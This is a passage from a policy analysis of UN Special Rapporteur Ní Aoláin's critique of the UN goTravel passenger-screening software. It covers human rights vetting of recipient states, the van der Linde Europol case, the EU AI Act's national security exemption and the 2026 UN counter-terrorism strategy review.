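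The Dutch system is better than that. Passengers can request their data and complain to the defence ministry's data protection officer or the national privacy regulator, according to the Royal Netherlands Marechaussee's *Passenger data*. The regulator is willing to confront the government. In February 2023 it told ministers to immediately stop processing every air passenger's details, DutchNews (2023) reported. Such a system can pass the test of independence and, for residents, perhaps the test of accessibility, but it still can't resolve a complaint in time for a passenger to board a flight that leaves in an hour.

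### The case of Frank van der Linde

A Dutch case, not one of Ní Aoláin's examples, shows how slow a remedy can be even for a persistent European citizen. Frank van der Linde campaigns in Amsterdam against racism and for migrants and homeless people. In 2018 the Dutch police listed him as an extreme left-wing activist in their database on terrorism, extremism and radicalisation. He had no criminal record at the time, according to Fair Trials, which campaigns for the rights of suspects. The police also sent his data to Europol, the EU's police agency, under the heading "terrorism".

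According to Heise's *38C3*, the Amsterdam police wrote in January 2023 that the system had offered "no more suitable option" and that they had not meant to link him to terrorism. But the menu had no entry for activism because Europol has no mandate to deal with it, so the officers should have taken the missing option as a reason not to send the file.

Van der Linde learned of the listing in 2019, and Europol refused to show him its file. He complained to the EU's data protection supervisor in October 2020 and won in September 2022, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Surveillance and hidden data sharing by Europol*. By then Europol had tried to delete the data. He still did not get the file immediately, because enforcement had to wait for a separate Dutch case. In that case, according to Statewatch's *Activist demands compensation from Europol for illegal surveillance*, the police withheld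 information so often that an Amsterdam court appointed an independent expert to check what they still held. He has since sued Europol for damages at the EU's General Court, according to his lawyers' statement, *Europol charged by activist for violating fundamental rights*.

So he had an independent remedy, but it was not prompt, and for years it was of little practical use. The case concerns police files, not goTravel. Some safeguards did work, since Interpol, which also received his record, judged it irrelevant and deleted it. The Dutch authorities have paid him about €500,000 in damages and penalties over his many disputes with them, according to GeenStijl, a blog hostile to him, which took the figure from the newspaper Het Parool in September 2026. But he is a full-time activist who has spent years on these cases, and a traveller stranded at a foreign airport could hardly do the same.

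## What does she want done before such tools are used, and what has been done?

Ní Aoláin wants governments and UN bodies to examine how a security technology will affect human rights while they are still designing it. If they can't use it lawfully, she wants them to delay it or give it up. In October 2023 she called on the UN to pause its goTravel programme and carry out an independent review. The UN continued the programme, and by December 2025 seven countries were running the software, up from two. The software still contained no AI.

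### Her demands

The March 2023 report ends with a long list of recommendations. The ones that matter most here are these:

- Law: states should pass comprehensive privacy and data protection laws, which must also cover data they collect on security grounds.
- Due diligence: companies and UN bodies should check what harm a technology may do to human rights and act on the result. Companies that fail to do so should face significant penalties.
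- Oversight: the bodies that supervise intelligence agencies need enough money and technical skill, and direct access to the agencies' operational systems, stored data and audit trails.
- Transfers: states should stop supplying high-risk technology to governments with poor human rights records.

The most practical demand is for overseers to have direct access. Ní Aoláin explains that this would let them make random checks and unannounced inspections, and look for data that a filter should have removed. With direct access to the German passenger system, overseers could find out what happened in its 4,615 pattern cases, which the public has no way to learn.

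She also wants agencies to stop sharing intelligence with foreign partners that consistently violate human rights, because an agency loses control of data it has shared. She does not discuss the risk that these partners will stop passing on warnings if they get nothing in return. Some of the agencies with the worst records work in the countries where terrorist groups are strongest.

Ní Aoláin wants a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and a halt to remote biometric recognition in public places until the authorities can show that it is accurate, lawful and non-discriminatory. She also supports suspending transfers of surveillance technology. She does not ask for a ban on all AI in counter-terrorism, or for a similar halt to predictive software.

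Her draft rules for spyware show what she means by protecting rights at the design stage. The spyware would have to make its user choose which data to collect, instead of taking everything on a phone. It would also have to keep a permanent record of each use, which nobody could edit. A company could sell the spyware only if it could prove "no tangible risk" of the buyer violating human rights, and a promise from the buyer would not be enough. Taken literally, this requirement comes close to a ban, since no seller could prove that about any police force.

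### The UN's own test

The UN already has a rule for deciding whom it may help. Its Human Rights Due Diligence Policy, published in 2013, covers UN support to outside security forces, including border agencies and the civilian departments above them. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT), which leads the passenger-data programme, accepts that the policy applies to it. As Ní Aoláin summarises the policy, a UN body must consider six things before it gives support:

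1. the recipient's record of obeying human rights, humanitarian and refugee law
2. whether the recipient has held violators to account
3. whether it has taken adequate steps to prevent more violations
4. how giving or refusing support would affect the UN's influence over it
5. whether the UN could monitor how the recipient uses the support
6. the overall risk that the recipient will still commit grave violations

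The UN may go ahead only if it finds no substantial grounds for believing that there is a real risk of such violations.

goTravel does badly on monitoring, because the UN sees none of the passenger data. Influence is the best argument for supplying it. A government that wants the software has a reason to accept the UN's advice on its privacy law, and the UN loses that opening if it refuses to talk. But the government has much less reason to listen once the software is running on its own computers.

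The word "grave" also makes the test hard to apply to data. Looking up a journalist's bookings without good reason violates the journalist's privacy but may not be a grave violation, whereas torturing the journalist after an arrest at the airport certainly would be. An assessor therefore has to consider what the police are likely to do with a match, as well as what the software does.

It is also hard to decide whose record to examine. The passenger information unit that receives goTravel is often new and has no record. An assessor who looked only at the unit would find nothing wrong, even if the country's secret police would receive the unit's results. Ní Aoláin looks instead at the record of the whole state, which seems right for a system that many agencies can use.

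### How the UN checked the recipients

UNOCT said it considered human rights in a "deep-dive assessment" of each state. Ní Aoláin describes these assessments as meetings, often by video, in which the state's officials discussed their technical needs with experts from UNOCT, Interpol, the UN's civil aviation agency and other partners. States also answered a questionnaire about their laws, institutions and computer systems.

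UNOCT showed her the questionnaire, which is not public, but she could not establish how far anyone checked the answers. The UN did not appear to ask local civil society groups or human rights experts for information. The UN human rights office sometimes briefed the programme on a state's laws and record when asked. As far as she knew, the office took no part in negotiations and had no continuing role in checking compliance.

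A government could therefore largely provide its own description of itself, and one that planned to track dissidents would be unlikely to disclose this on a form. The later safeguards, advice on legislation and signed assurances, also depended on the government's good faith.

Her main evidence that the checks were too weak is the list of 65 states then preparing to receive goTravel. It included Sudan, whose government was under a UN arms embargo because of serious concerns about violations of human rights and the laws of war. She also named Azerbaijan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Mali, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Tajikistan and Vietnam. UN human rights bodies had criticised these states for abuses ranging from torture to violations of privacy. She concluded that the UN had either not analysed their records rigorously or given the results too little weight.

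This does not quite follow, because these states were candidates and the UN could still have refused them. UNOCT's *goTravel FAQ* lists seven countries that were running goTravel in December 2025 and four that were installing it. None of the eleven candidates is among them. Vetting may be the reason, but so could war, lack of money or slow legislation. More than 15 other countries, which UNOCT does not name, were preparing to adopt the software.

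The UN also kept helping at least one of the eleven, Nigeria. CT Travel's *Q1 2025 Newsletter* (2025) reports that the UN trained staff at the country's new passenger-targeting centre in February 2025. Training also counts as support under the due diligence policy, so the UN should have assessed the risk before providing it.

Ní Aoláin also objected to the programme's March 2023 evaluation, because two of the programme's own agencies had hired the evaluators. She would have expected a fully independent review involving the UN's human rights and refugee agencies or a panel of recognised experts, and she regretted that nobody had consulted her. She still relies on the evaluators' admission that the UN could not enforce states' promises.

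### The UN's answer

UNOCT's *goTravel*, an undated web page about the software and human rights, does not mention her paper but responds to several of her concerns. It describes these steps:

1. The state completes a questionnaire, and the UN discusses its laws, institutions and privacy rules with it. The UN then writes a plan that includes human rights safeguards, and the state signs an agreement to follow the plan and obey international law.
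2. The state drafts its passenger-data law and the rules for its passenger information unit.
3. With UN guidance, the state assesses the effects on privacy. It can then sign a licence for goTravel and begin testing.
4. Once the state has adopted the law, the unit can start work with live data. The UN trains a data protection officer to audit what the unit does.

Officials must record a reason for their actions in the system, and a person must assess every match before anyone acts on it. UNOCT adds that goTravel filters out dietary preferences, so a state cannot use a halal or kosher meal as a risk indicator. The filter removes one proxy for religion, but a state can still build indicators from flight routes.

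These are real safeguards, and the privacy assessment comes before the unit handles live passenger data, as Ní Aoláin wanted. But the state carries out the assessment itself, and the data protection officer works within the same state. That may be enough in Norway, but in a country where the government controls the courts and regulators, the officer may be unable to stop an abuse or even report it safely. UNOCT gives no example of a government it has refused.

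UNOCT and Ní Aoláin also disagree about the agreements that states sign. She says the human rights promises in them are not legally binding, while UNOCT describes the software agreement as "a legally binding document". Even if UNOCT is right, the UN would have to discover a breach without seeing the data. But the agreement lasts five years, so the UN could refuse to renew it with a state that had abused the system. It could at least stop providing updates and support, even if the state kept a working copy.

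### goTravel after the call for a pause

The programme continued without a pause. UNOCT's news list, *New Articles*, includes a seminar in Armenia in November 2025, the opening of Moldova's passenger unit headquarters, advanced training in the Philippines and a planning workshop in Indonesia. The seven countries fully running the software at the end of 2025 were Botswana, Georgia, Luxembourg, Moldova, Mongolia, Norway and the Philippines. Algeria, Argentina, Sierra Leone and Switzerland were installing it.

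| | October 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries running goTravel | 2 | 7 |
| Countries preparing | 65 in negotiation | 4 installing, more than 15 preparing |
| AI | planned | not available, possible in the next generation |
| Checks on each passenger at check-in | planned | still planned |
| Data from ships, trains and coaches | planned | still planned |

The seven countries processed over 63 million passenger records in the first nine months of 2025. UNOCT says that 99% of passengers go through without any manual check. If that round figure applies to these records, officials checked about 630,000 of them manually. That 1% would be about seven times the share in Germany, where the system flagged 0.14% of passengers. UNOCT does not say how many of the matches were correct, so the accuracy of goTravel is as unclear as when Ní Aoláin complained about it.

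UNOCT has become more cautious about AI. In 2023 it expected future versions of goTravel to support machine learning, but now says only that they "might". It is studying the risks of bias and unexplained results, and says that passenger units cannot depend on "black-box models when fundamental rights are at stake". This is close to Ní Aoláin's view and to the EU court's bar on self-learning systems. Her paper may have influenced UNOCT, but so may the software's users. According to UNOCT, the countries in the user group set requirements to bring goTravel closer to the EU's passenger-data directive and recent EU court rulings. Luxembourg, an EU member, has to comply with both.

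A pause in goTravel would have had a limited effect on passenger screening worldwide. Statewatch cites a 2024 UN count of 67 states with a working system for booking records, far more than use goTravel. It also found that at least 14 more states had approved or started work on legislation within three years. States would still have had binding international duties to develop such systems. The pause would mainly have affected those that could not easily build or buy their own.

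The independent human rights review that Ní Aoláin requested does not appear to have taken place. The UN's internal oversight office did a broader evaluation of UNOCT as a whole in 2025. *Beyond Incremental Reform* (Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) cites that evaluation in its study of the UN's counter-terrorism work. The study was written for the Global Center on Cooperative Security, a policy organisation, and drew on discussions with more than 100 civil society groups, governments and UN officials.

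Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues found that UN bodies often treat human rights risk assessments as "procedural hurdles" and face few consequences if they go ahead despite clear risks. They attribute this partly to funding. UNOCT had received $402 million in contributions by May 2025, and it relies overwhelmingly on funds that donors earmark for particular projects. An office funded this way has a reason to keep its projects going, even when an assessment gives grounds for stopping them.

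The study covers the whole UN system, so it does not prove that anyone mishandled a particular goTravel assessment. The Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland funded the study. They are unlikely to have done so out of hostility to the programme, since the Netherlands donated the original software, Norway uses it and Switzerland is installing it.

### National security exemptions

In March 2023 the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, was drafting a convention on AI. Both drafts excluded national security uses. Ní Aoláin warned that leaving out EU agencies such as Europol and Frontex, the border agency, would create "a realm of exceptionality" and set a terrible precedent. She was not quite consistent about exemptions, since she asked the EU to keep any exemptions proportionate in the body of her report but to remove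 them in her recommendations.

The EU kept the exemption in the final AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a private company. Ní Aoláin got part of what she wanted, because the Act covers EU agencies and products that companies sell for both intelligence work and ordinary policing. If a police force adopts a military system, the Act applies to that use too.

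Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. This rule is very close to Ní Aoláin's principle that an AI assessment alone cannot justify suspicion.

But the national security exemption applies to this ban too, so an intelligence service may be free to use a program that the Act bans the police from using. The Act also does not treat a system as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, so a passenger profile that officials wrote by hand may fall outside the Act. The EU court's limits on passenger data still apply to such a profile.

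Governments have a serious argument for the exemption. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and intelligence agencies already work under national rules. Documenting a system for outside regulators could also reveal an agency's methods to the people it is watching. And the European Convention on Human Rights still binds states when they use systems exempt from the AI Act.

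The need for secrecy is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from an overseer with security clearance. Giving overseers direct access, as Ní Aoláin demands, would deal with most of the problem. The exemption leaves each country to decide whether to provide such oversight. Whether the exemption applies also depends heavily on how a country classifies the work, since terrorism is both a crime and a threat to national security. The same check on the same passenger could count as policing in one country and as intelligence work in another.

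The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It excludes national defence, which Ní Aoláin had said it must cover. Governments may also exclude activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these still comply with international human rights law. That condition is worth including, but it adds little to governments' existing obligations under other treaties.

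### The 2026 strategy review

UN member states had a chance to strengthen oversight of UNOCT in 2026, when they reviewed the Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy. The General Assembly adopted the strategy in 2006, and it is supposed to set UNOCT's direction. Ní Aoláin had asked states to commit to independent oversight of the Office.

The Assembly had adopted every previous review by consensus. This time the United States called for a vote, and the text passed 140 to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against and Japan abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*. APP's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on ninth review of Counterterrorism Strategy* reported the result on 3 July.

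The new text changed very little. Israel's delegate called it "almost identical" to the June 2023 version, according to the United Nations transcript of the debate, and that version predates Ní Aoláin's paper on goTravel. South Africa voted for the text, but its delegate called it a "technical rollover" and a lost opportunity. The CSO Coalition on Human Rights and Counter-Terrorism, a group of civil society organisations, was "hugely disappointed" that states had not agreed on stronger language about the accountability and oversight of the UN's own counter-terrorism bodies.

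The American delegate complained about accountability too, accusing UNOCT of building an empire and wasting taxpayers' money. But the United States wanted a much shorter strategy, without what it considered unnecessary references to gender and diversity. It did not ask for closer checks on the human rights records of states that receive UN help.

AI came up in the debate mainly as something terrorists might use. Egypt's delegate said that Islamic countries had proposed a warning about this and that the negotiators had rejected it. Governments' use of AI, which worried Ní Aoláin, received much less attention. Ben Saul, the Australian lawyer who succeeded her as Special Rapporteur, has addressed it in a position paper.
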